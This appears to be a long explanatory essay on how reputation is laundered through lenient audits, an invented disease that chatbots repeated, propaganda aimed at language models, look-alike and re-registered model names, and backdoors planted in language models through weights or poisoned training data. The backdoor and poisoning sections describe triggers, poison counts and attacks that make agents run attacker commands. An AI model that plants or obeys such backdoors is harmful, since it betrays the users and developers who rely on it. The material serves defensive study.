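Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure of air and water pollution (a standard deviation measures how much factories typically differ from one another). The reduction was modest, but it shows that the factories had been responding to the auditors' leniency, since some cleaned up when false reports no longer protected them.

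The trial doesn't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them all together. A reformer who copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect. A SOC 2 audit may also be harder to recheck than a chimney. A second technician can measure the same chimney a few weeks later, but a second auditor checking whether a company inspected its laptops last spring would have to use records that the company itself kept.

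### Auditing AI developers

A SOC 2 report on an AI developer covers its data security. Several recent proposals would also have outsiders audit developers' claims about the safety of their models. The lessons from Gujarat apply to these audits too, since an AI developer has at least as much to gain from a lenient auditor as a factory does.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification meant to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Readers now see the same word, "audited", whether the auditor spent a week reading documents or a year with access to the company's systems. The levels would help them tell the difference.

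A level describes how closely the auditor looked but doesn't determine who picks or pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want safeguards for auditors' independence, but a lenient firm could award a high level as easily as a clean SOC 2 opinion. Someone other than the developer would have to check that the auditor had the access the level implies.

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of large AI developers, so a developer cannot decline to be audited. But Gujarat's factories were also legally required to hire auditors, and under the usual system the audits mostly gave false reassurance about their smoke. If a developer can choose and pay its own auditor, a requirement like Illinois's needs an outside recheck to avoid the same result.

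California's AB 1405 would create a public register where AI auditors enrol with the state, and a way for people to report an auditor's misconduct. Companies would still choose and pay their own auditors. The state would do some checking, but mostly after a complaint, and a company that has received a quick and favourable audit has little reason to complain. SOC 2 auditors are already licensed, and state boards can discipline them, but the public accusations against Delve came from an anonymous customer with a leaked spreadsheet.

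In September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so each company can keep control over who audits it and on what terms.

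Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. If that person only collects the auditors' reports, the government will know about as much as a buyer with a supplier's SOC 2 report. Repeating some of the auditors' tests would require access to the developers' models and records, which a developer could refuse under a voluntary accord.

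## Bixonimania: how an invented disease gained a reputation

Scientists sometimes cite sources without reading them, just as some software buyers accept an audit report without opening it. In March 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, began publishing material about bixonimania, an eyelid condition she had made up. By April chatbots were describing it to users, and in November a peer-reviewed article cited it as real.

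The idea came from her teaching, as she explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. Few of her students, most of them in medicine or psychology, understood where language models get their data. She wanted an example they could follow from the first loose mention of a condition to a chatbot's answer. The disease she invented, bixonimania, supposedly turned eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens.

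### Two blog posts and two preprints

The name first appeared on 16 March 2024 on Medium, a website where anyone can publish. Osmanovic Thunström's team posted twice there, then submitted *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) to the preprint server Preprints.org. According to the server's own record, it received the paper on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online the next day. The second paper, *Bixonimania* (2024), went online on 6 May and described a randomised trial of blue light that never took place.

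Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* draws on a report in Nature to describe chatbots' answers that April. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

Some of these answers came before 26 April, when the blog posts were the only published source, so neither preprint can explain them. Osmanovic Thunström had expected some kind of filter and was surprised that even the blogs got through.

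She describes the experiment mainly in terms of training data, especially Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages that AI developers train on. But developers usually need months to train and test a model, so a chatbot that described the condition a few weeks after the first post had more likely found it by searching the web. The difference affects how quickly false information can be removed. A deleted page soon drops out of search results, but a model that has learned from the page retains the information until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

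Part of an answer may also have come from the question. Some questions used the name bixonimania, and chatbots sometimes make up a meaning for an unknown word. A user who also mentioned screens would have supplied the cause.

Conversations in which the user described only symptoms are much better evidence, because a chatbot is very unlikely to produce an invented name by chance. Osmanovic Thunström also tried this. The chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she ruled those out and mentioned her screen time. Someone who asked one question about pink eyelids would probably have got a sensible answer.

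### Clues in the preprints

Osmanovic Thunström filled both papers with jokes so that any careful reader would see they were fake. Readers can spot some of the clues without medical knowledge.

| Clue | First preprint | Second preprint | What a reader needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence "this entire paper is made up" | Yes | No | Nothing |
| "Made-up" patients or participants | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
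| Money from the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, for "advanced trickery" | Yes | Yes | Nothing, though it helps to know The Simpsons |
| Thanks to a professor at the Starfleet Academy, with a lab on the USS Enterprise | Yes | No | Star Trek |
| A university that does not exist | Yes | Yes | A web search |
| A lead author whose name means "lying loser" | Yes | Yes | A translation tool |
| Blue light with a wavelength of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green to red | Yes | Yes | School physics |
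| Skin types Q and Z | No | Yes | Dermatology |

The first preprint also fails a check that needs only arithmetic. Its software supposedly gave the right answer for 94% of people with bixonimania, 90% of people without it, and 92% of everyone tested. The overall figure is halfway between the other two, so about half of those tested must have had the condition. But according to the paper, the condition affects one person in 90,000, or about 90,000 people worldwide, and the study used millions of images. If half of two million images showed patients, each of those 90,000 people would have had to supply about 11.

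The second preprint is inconsistent in simpler ways. Its abstract describes 50 participants divided into two groups, but its table lists 50 in each group. Three of its nine references have bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the name existed.

### Why the clues did not work

A chatbot that answered before the preprints were online could not have seen the jokes in them. One likely reason chatbots were fooled later is that neither abstract says the condition is fictional. The clearest statement that it is fictional appears in the results of the first paper, and a search tool may give a model only the title and a short extract.

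A model trained on the full text could fail to learn that bixonimania is invented for a different reason. Training teaches a model which words tend to appear together, and the preprints repeatedly mention bixonimania alongside eyelids and blue light. One sentence saying that the paper is made up does little to weaken that association unless the model also learns to apply that sentence to the rest of the paper. Nobody appears to have tested which of these explanations is right.

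Researchers who cited the condition had better opportunities to notice that it was invented. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), published in the journal Cureus on 27 November 2024, reports a study of 250 patients at a hospital in northern India. The patients had dark circles around their eyes, known medically as periorbital melanosis (POM). The paper calls bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure".

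The three authors cited the second preprint, which lacks the most famous clue, the sentence about the entire paper being made up. But it refers to its participants as made-up several times, and its abstract mentions skin types Q and Z. Dermatologists classify skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from I to VI, so the authors could have noticed the joke from the abstract alone.

Smithsonian magazine concludes that scientists who cited the preprints had not read them. That is probably right, but it doesn't explain how Banchhor and colleagues came across the condition. They might have searched for papers on blue light, or a chatbot might have suggested the reference.

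The claim also fitted their results. Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time and those with mild ones averaged 3.1, a difference that a condition caused by screens would help explain. Surgisphere's hydroxychloroquine paper likewise fitted what many doctors already believed.

### How the reputation grew

Each publication made the invented disease look better supported, although no new person had examined a patient.

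| Step | What it added | What anyone checked |
|---|---|---|
| Blog posts, March 2024 | A public page that search tools could find | Nothing |
| Preprints, April and May 2024 | The look of research, a university's name and a permanent identifier | The server approved both papers, but nobody peer reviewed them |
| Chatbot answers, from April 2024 | A fluent explanation from a well-known company's product | No sign of a check on whether the disease existed |
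| Article in Cureus, November 2024 | Three named dermatologists and a peer-reviewed journal | Peer review, which missed the false reference |
| Later chatbot answers | A journal article for search tools and training data to pick up | Unknown |

For the second step, Osmanovic Thunström invented a university because AI developers rank universities highly as sources, and a researcher because people trust a named person at an institution more than they trust a company. She had not expected preprints to count for much, and calls them academia's tabloids.

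The first preprint also made the blog look more authoritative. Its reference list attributes one of the Medium posts to "The Bixonimania Research Foundation", though it labels the entry as fictional. Someone who skimmed the list would also see a task force and a case study on bixonimania among genuine research, such as a 1998 paper on document recognition. The Gothenburg team had made up the foundation, the task force and the case study, so these seemingly independent sources all came from one group.

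Suppose, for illustration, that only one unfamiliar disease name in a hundred is real, and that a page describing a disease is three times as likely to exist if the disease is real than if it is not. Four independent pages would raise the probability that the disease is real from 1% to 45%. If one person wrote all four, they count as a single page, and the probability rises only to about 3%.

The Cureus article added the most to bixonimania's reputation, because its authors were real doctors with no part in the experiment. Osmanovic Thunström believes that their citation made chatbots more confident in bixonimania. This is plausible, but she has not reported comparing the same chatbot's answers with and without the article.

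It is also uncertain whether the chatbots helped the false claim reach the journal. If Banchhor and colleagues found the preprint through an ordinary search, the chatbots and the journal picked up the claim independently. If a chatbot led them to it, its mistake put the claim back into the scientific literature as a citation, which other AI systems could then read.

Human reviewers can approve a report of an invented condition even when no chatbot is involved. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* describes a case report in the journal Medicine about a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. The author had taken the case from an April Fools' joke published in 2015. A week after The Scientist wrote about the report, Medicine retracted it and five other papers that shared authors with it.

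### A reference that really exists

Unchecked references are a wider problem in journals. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an audit of PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, that flagged thousands of suspected fabricated references. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Typically, the title and authors were plausible but nonexistent, and the identifier led to an unrelated paper.

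Software can catch that kind of fabrication by following the identifier and comparing titles. It would have passed the bixonimania reference, because the preprint existed, its title matched and its link worked. Someone had to read at least the abstract to discover the problem.

Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026. According to the retraction notice, the article had three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and the editors no longer trusted the work's accuracy or provenance. The authors disagreed with the decision. They have an argument, since bixonimania takes up one sentence of their discussion and none of their measurements depends on it. But readers can't inspect the records of the 250 patients, so they have to rely on the authors' care, and citing a paper about made-up people is evidence that the authors were careless.

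Preprints.org later withdrew the second preprint, on 10 April 2026, three days after Nature reported on the experiment, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content". It has also taken down the first. The two papers had been online for almost two years, although their contents were obviously fabricated from the start.

### Why a correct answer now proves little

ChatGPT could still suggest bixonimania to users in 2025, according to Smithsonian magazine. After the Nature report, several chatbots began to give corrected answers.

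Those corrections are weak evidence that chatbots have become better at spotting false sources. A search for bixonimania now returns news articles and a Wikipedia page about the hoax, so a chatbot that gave the wrong answer in 2024 would give the right one today even if it still repeats whatever it finds.

A fair retest would need a newly invented disease that no journalist has written about. The invention would have to stay secret until the test was over, and each invented name would be useful only once.

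### What one invented disease can show

This one experiment is enough to show that a small team can, with little effort, get a fictional disease into the answers of several major chatbots. Osmanovic Thunström put out only a few mentions of the disease and ran no mass campaign.

The bixonimania case can't show how often such an attempt would succeed. Someone else may have invented a disease that year and given up when no chatbot mentioned it, and nobody would have written about that. It also doesn't show which element mattered, because the blogs, the fake university and the scientific format were all used together.

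A controlled version of the bixonimania experiment might use 40 invented diseases. The researchers could describe ten in blog posts, ten in preprints and ten in both, and publish nothing about the last ten. They would ask every chatbot the same questions about all 40. Answers about the unpublished diseases would show how often chatbots make things up, and comparing them with the other answers would show the effect of each kind of publication. Other researchers have run controlled tests of whether models repeat false claims, including one study that gave 20 models such claims in clinical-looking text.

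Osmanovic Thunström also had to limit the harm, so she consulted doctors and patients beforehand and chose a mild condition. Because an experimenter can't ethically use a fake cancer treatment, this kind of test can't show whether chatbots are more careful when a mistake would be dangerous.

### The Pravda network

Osmanovic Thunström used a handful of pages, but the Pravda network works on a far larger scale. Its websites, about 150 of them, republish pro-Russian material in many languages. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites attract few human readers, the project suggested that their real purpose might be to feed material to AI models, a practice it called "LLM grooming".

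NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of the network's influence in March 2025. It chose 15 false claims the network had spread and put each one to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. About 33% of the 450 answers repeated the false claim and 48% debunked it. In 56 answers, or 12%, the chatbot linked to the network's articles.

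Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, audited four chatbots and found much less disinformation. Only 5% of answers repeated it, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, usually with a warning that the source was unverified or disputed. The chatbots cited these sites mainly on subjects that more reliable outlets had barely covered. They therefore blame these gaps in coverage, known as data voids, rather than successful manipulation of the models.

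The two audits disagree less than their figures of 33% and 5% suggest. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the false claim was true or asked for help spreading it, which makes a bad answer more likely. A chatbot that repeated a claim might also have learned it elsewhere or gone along with the user. Links to the network are better evidence that a chatbot used it, and the audits' figures for links are 12% and 8%.

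In August 2025 NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of answers, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The audit covered false news claims in general, so the increase doesn't measure the Pravda network's influence. It does suggest a drawback of answering every question, since a chatbot that never declines has to use poor pages when it finds nothing better.

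Bixonimania fits the explanation based on gaps. Thousands of reliable pages describe conjunctivitis, and one false blog post among them would probably change nothing. The only pages about bixonimania were the false posts, so even a search tool that ranked sources perfectly would have put one of them first.

Volume can still help propagandists by letting them fill many gaps at once. The Pravda network publishes 3.6 million articles a year, or nearly 10,000 a day. When it spreads a newly invented story, fact-checkers may need days to notice and answer it. Until they do, a chatbot that searches for the story may find only the network's version.

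## AI models downloaded under a trusted name

The chatbots that described bixonimania were repeating pages that anyone could open, but when a falsehood is in the model itself, nobody can find it by reading the model's weights. GPT-J-6B, a language model that the research group EleutherAI distributes for free, is a file of about six billion numerical weights. Training adjusts all of them together, so reading them would not show a user what the model's makers had taught it.

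A user who downloads an AI model can check its answers against what she knows, or she can trust the name on the file. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, each model's address consists of an account name and a model name, such as EleutherAI/gpt-j-6B. One line of code can download a model from its address.

### One false fact under a misspelt name

In 2023 Huynh and Hardouin, two employees of Mithril Security, altered GPT-J-6B to show how little a downloaded model reveals about its origin. *PoisonGPT* describes how they used a published editing method to change a single fact, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but answered other questions normally. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h" in EleutherAI.

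Hugging Face lets only EleutherAI's own administrators upload to the real account, so the fake could reach only people who got the name wrong. According to the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI, but the warning did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the copy after the company that made it announced what it had done. Huynh and Hardouin report no victims, so their demonstration can't show how many people a look-alike name would fool.

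The original and altered models differed by 0.1% in accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of how well models recognise toxic statements, so a website that used the test to screen uploads would have accepted both.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because ToxiGen has no questions about the moon. A history quiz with the right question would have exposed the edit, but a tester can't know which question that is. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an attacker changes one fact out of 100,000 and a tester checks 1,000 at random. The altered model passes 99% of the time and an unaltered one always passes, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 1.01 and the tester has learned almost nothing.

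Mithril Security's article advertises a tool the company was about to launch for proving where models come from. This commercial interest is a reason to be wary of the article's warnings about harm to democracies. It matters less for the benchmark scores, because Huynh and Hardouin published the commands for repeating the test.

### Abandoned account names

A user who spells a model's name correctly can still download a stranger's file. In September 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that anyone could register a Hugging Face account name after its owner had deleted the account. The new owner could then upload a model under the old address, and software that still used that address would download it.

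Unit 42 illustrates this with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, the address stops working and users notice. But suppose another company buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and then deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so users don't have to change their code. If a stranger then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a model under the original model's name, the redirect stops and users receive the stranger's model without interruption.

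Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two services for running models, both offered Hugging Face models whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, researchers at Unit 42 registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model containing hidden code under it. When they deployed these models, the code gave them access to the environment where each model was running. On Google's service this was a container with limited reach, while on Microsoft's they gained whatever permissions the deployed model had. They removed the code afterwards.

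Kaggle, a data science site that Google owns, also listed vulnerable models. So did thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known.

In Vertex AI, a green tick beside a model meant Google had verified that the model could run there. A customer could easily have read the tick as a judgement about the model's author, who no longer had an account. This is another form of laundered reputation, because a file from an unknown person reached customers through Google's catalogue.

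Unit 42 told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose owners' accounts no longer exist and blocks customers from deploying them. The scan should catch most abandoned names, but it might miss a name that someone re-registered within hours of its deletion, because the account would exist again by the next scan. Unit 42 described no comparable change by Microsoft or Hugging Face and wrote that the risk still existed.

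The researchers recommend that developers keep a checked copy of the model in their own storage, search their code for addresses that a stranger could claim, and request one exact version of a model instead of the latest. The version identifier comes from a hash of the files, so a stranger's upload would not match it and the download would fail.

### Backdoors that no test can find

A backdoor can be much harder to find than PoisonGPT's false fact, which a determined tester could eventually have found. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour when the input contains a particular signal, called a trigger. The attacker can choose a trigger that nobody would type by accident.

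In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has kept a secret key, and for a fee it tells applicants how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

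Their definition compares two ways of producing a model. Honest training produces a model h. The dishonest trainer produces a model h̃ together with a secret key, which lets her take any input x and find a very similar input x′ that reverses the answer:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

Here the two possible answers are +1 and −1, for approve and refuse. The backdoor is undetectable if every test that a computer could finish in a reasonable time gives practically the same results on both models:

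Pr[test flags h̃] ≈ Pr[test flags h]

The remaining gap shrinks towards zero very quickly as the key gets longer. In the terms of the first section, any practical test has a likelihood ratio of about 1, though a tester with unlimited computing power might still find a difference.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this in two settings. In the first, the tester can only submit inputs and see the model's answers. The trainer adds a digital signature check to an ordinary model, and the model reverses its answer when fine details of the input form a valid signature. The tester would have to forge a signature to find even one such input. The proof works for any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and assumes only that the signature scheme is secure. However, someone who could examine the weights might notice the added check.

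In the second setting, the tester sees everything, including the weights and the training data. The trainer uses the normal training method on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, such as problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers use to build encryption.

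Someone who downloads a model has its weights, so the second result is the relevant one, and it is much narrower. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two simple kinds of model, neither of them a language model. If their assumptions hold, no general method can detect every backdoor, but they have not shown that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. Their results also concern a dishonest trainer, so they don't help an attacker who can only influence the training data.

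### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Defenders can reply that they don't need to find a backdoor if they can disable it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them, which does no harm if there are none. They credit the comparison to Or Zamir, one of the researchers behind the 2022 result.

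Their idea is to avoid asking the model the question that the attacker has prepared for. They explain it with a calculator that keeps only the last digits of each sum, and that gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. Suppose it keeps two digits and a user wants 27 + 45. She picks a random number, say 60, and asks three other questions:

27 + 60 = 87

45 − 60 = −15, which becomes 85

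87 + 85 = 172, which becomes 72

The random number cancels out, leaving the answer to her original question. If each of the three steps is right 85% of the time, independently of the others, all three are right about 61% of the time. She repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result, which is almost certain to be correct. Even if the calculator always gets 27 + 45 wrong, she gets the right answer without discovering the fault.

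This works because addition follows a rule that connects the answer to one question with the answers to others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers are close to certain simple mathematical functions, including straight-line formulas, polynomials and small decision trees. A bank's loan decisions might be close enough to such a function. But no such rule connects the name of the first man on the moon with the answers to a set of random questions, so the proofs offer no protection against PoisonGPT.

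The 2022 paper also discusses cruder defenses. The bank could train the model a little further on its own data to try to disrupt the backdoor, but a signature-based backdoor can survive this. The bank could also add random noise to each application so that the applicant's small changes no longer matter. But the noise has to be larger than those changes, and a trainer who expects it can design a trigger that requires larger changes. Enough noise would also spoil the model's answers to honest applications.

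A proof of training, like those for the hospital dataset, could stop the dishonest trainer, but it would also have to cover the random numbers, because she could use the right method on the right data and still tamper with the starting point.

### 250 documents in the training data

An honest company can also release a model with a backdoor, because it trains its models on web pages that strangers wrote. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so the same share soon amounts to more pages than an attacker could realistically control.

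In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model read about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest read about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

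The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. To measure this, the team gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and calculated the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 already meant visibly worse writing.

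The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. With 250, perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, or about one token in 600,000.

The team found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the team raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

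Gibberish does little harm, and a user who saw it would know that something was wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that the pattern might not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that every commercial model goes through. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

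### Follow-up studies in 2026

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a backdoor with a more dangerous aim, which was to make an AI agent download and run an attacker's program. The researchers trained models with up to 4 billion weights on poisoned web text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. Two of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando, had worked on the 250-document study.

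The table shows the share of test requests on which an agent, after all later training, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. The trigger was either a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, or an ordinary file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's own request.

| Poisoned documents | Model size (weights) | Trigger | Requests on which the attack worked |
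|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Rare symbols | 0% |
| 250 | 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion | File path | 0% |
| 2,500 | 4 billion | Rare symbols | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 4 billion | Rare symbols | 0.8% |
| 0.1% of the training data | 4 billion | Rare symbols | 10.5% |
| 0.1% of the training data | 4 billion | File path | 92.7% |

The rows with a document count come from single runs, which probably explains why 2,500 documents seem to do better than 50,000. The 0.1% share is roughly half a million documents, judging by the counts Hu and colleagues give for smaller shares. While 250 documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish, the same number had no measurable effect on these agents. The attack on the agents became reliable only with about 2,000 times as many.

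Standard tests did not reveal the backdoor. After the first stage of training, poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. In the more effective attack, the poisoned documents also read like ordinary technical writing, so a filter for strange text would catch little. Hu and colleagues think it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, because the agent has to issue the command whatever the trigger is.

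The evidence on model size is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, larger models were easier to attack, and success on the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion weights to 92.7% at 4 billion. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite for a subtler attack, in which planted public comments made models favour one name over another. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15%. The experiments planted different behaviours in models of different sizes, and all of these models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so I would not extend either trend to a commercial chatbot.

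Adding clean data is not a reliable fix either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes fine-tuning two small models on 600 poisoned examples that planted a persona linked to the name Michael. With up to 1,000 clean examples added, the models showed the persona at most 8.3% of the time when the name appeared. With 20,000, they showed it 71.9% and 77.3% of the time. The result depended heavily on the kind of clean data, and models whose clean examples were general instructions almost never showed the persona.

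Defenders have one theoretical advantage over an attacker who can only poison data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a trigger rule that is easy to plant through the labels on training examples can also be worked out. If a set of labelled examples is enough to teach the model the rule, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. Tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights were consistent with the proof.

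But the defender first needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and someone who has just downloaded a model has none. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or tampers with the random numbers, as the bank's dishonest supplier did.

### Signing models and logging the signatures

A model's maker can sign the model's files. To confirm who signed them, the user needs a reliable way to learn which key belongs to which maker, such as a trust list.

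Someone who steals a maker's signing key can sign files in the maker's name, and the maker may never find out. A transparency log, a public record of signatures that its operator can add to but can't secretly rewrite, makes such forgeries easier to notice. If users' software accepts only signatures that appear in the log, the thief has to publish the forged signature where the maker can see it. Someone still has to check the log. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares it to a shop's security cameras, which prevent few thefts if nobody watches the footage.

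According to transparency.dev, a full check of a log confirms four things: that an entry is in the log, that no earlier entry has been changed or removed, that everyone sees the same version, and that the entries are honest. Software can check the first three. The fourth needs someone who knows what should be in the log, because "lies can also be recorded in logs". Only the owner of a name can tell whether she made a signature logged under it.

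| Measure | PoisonGPT | A re-registered account name |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the signature | Works if the software expects EleutherAI's key. Fails if the user has asked for EleuterAI, which can sign its own files. | Works if the software remembers the first owner's key |
| Public log of signatures | Would list the fake under its own name, where EleutherAI might not look | Would show a new key under an old name, but the first owner may have stopped watching |
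| Asking for one exact version | Fails, because the user picks a version of the wrong model | Works |

Signing could even make a re-registered name more convincing. If the signing system identifies makers by their account names, the stranger who takes over DentalAI's name can get a valid signature as DentalAI. To prevent this, the system would have to tie the name to its first owner's key or never let anyone else use the name.

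The log for the Go programming language avoids part of this problem. It records a hash for every version of every software package, and anyone can check that no version has two different hashes. A similar log for models would expose a stranger who replaced an existing version, but not one who published a new version, since honest makers often do that too.

Web browsers have relied on logs of website certificates for years. transparency.dev lists AI models among the newer uses for such logs, but gives no figures for how many model makers take part. Signatures protect few people until the software that downloads models checks them by default. The thousands of projects that Unit 42 found in 2025 identified their models by name, and many users would not have known there was anything else to check.

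No signature or log would have protected against the 250 documents, because the company that trained on them would have signed its model in good faith.

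## What readers and AI users can check, and which checks work

Few AI users will check a model's signature or look through a transparency log. They judge an answer by reading it and perhaps by looking up where it came from. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) argues that people guard against misinformation by judging the source of a claim and whether its content fits what they already believe. The argument draws on research in psychology, linguistics and philosophy, though Sperber and colleagues call several of their assumptions speculative.

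### Judging the source and the content

A reliable source must know the truth (competence) and want to share it (benevolence). Both depend on the situation. In one of Sperber and colleagues' examples, Joan is a good guide to Japanese prints, but she is less reliable when she is selling one.

People are fairly good at allowing for a motive they know about. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* describes an experiment in which 626 American adults considered scenarios where someone gave them advice. In one, the adviser recommended a credit card and would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. The bigger the adviser's reward, the less the participants believed the advice, but the reward mattered less when they thought the adviser cared about them. However, the experimenters told everyone the size of the bonus, while someone reading a product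 review or a SOC 2 report may not know who paid for it.

Judging each source on each topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression. Sperber and colleagues describe a study in which people rated strangers' trustworthiness from photographs. Ratings made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. People form such impressions quickly, but the study did not test whether the impressions were right. Reputations can also be poorly founded, because most people who pass one on have never dealt with the source and are repeating what others think.

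A listener judges the content of a statement against the few related beliefs they bring to mind to understand it, and may notice a conflict. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Medical training takes years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil isn't a doctor. You will probably give up whichever belief you hold less firmly.

Readers who check a claim against their own beliefs will accept false claims that fit those beliefs and reject true claims that don't. The Lancet's hydroxychloroquine paper got through partly because most doctors already expected its conclusion. Readers also use only the beliefs that come to mind. A dermatologist who skims the bixonimania preprint for a fact about blue light may not think about skin types, and so miss the joke about types Q and Z.

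Readers may not check a claim that doesn't matter to them. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. People who were distracted at that moment tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people believe first and doubt later. But when other researchers used statements with more interesting consequences, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared.

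### Fact-checkers, historians and students

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 45 people judge live websites while thinking aloud. Ten were professional fact-checkers, ten were historians with doctorates, and 25 were first-year students at Stanford University. Participants could click on anything, leave the site and search the web.

In one task, they compared articles about bullying from two American medical groups. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's main journal. The American College of Pediatricians has an estimated 200 to 500 members. It broke away in 2002 because it opposed adoption by same-sex couples. Its article advised schools not to single out any group of pupils as likely targets of bullying.

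Another task used minimumwage.com, which argued against raising wages. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels ran both the site and its stated owner, the Employment Policies Institute, a supposedly nonpartisan research body. For the last task, participants had to find out who paid the legal costs of nine Californian pupils who sued over teachers' job protection. It was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur.

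| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the breakaway group (score out of 2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judging minimumwage.com, before a hint (out of 4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Traced minimumwage.com to the public relations firm | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Finding who paid for the lawsuit (out of 4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
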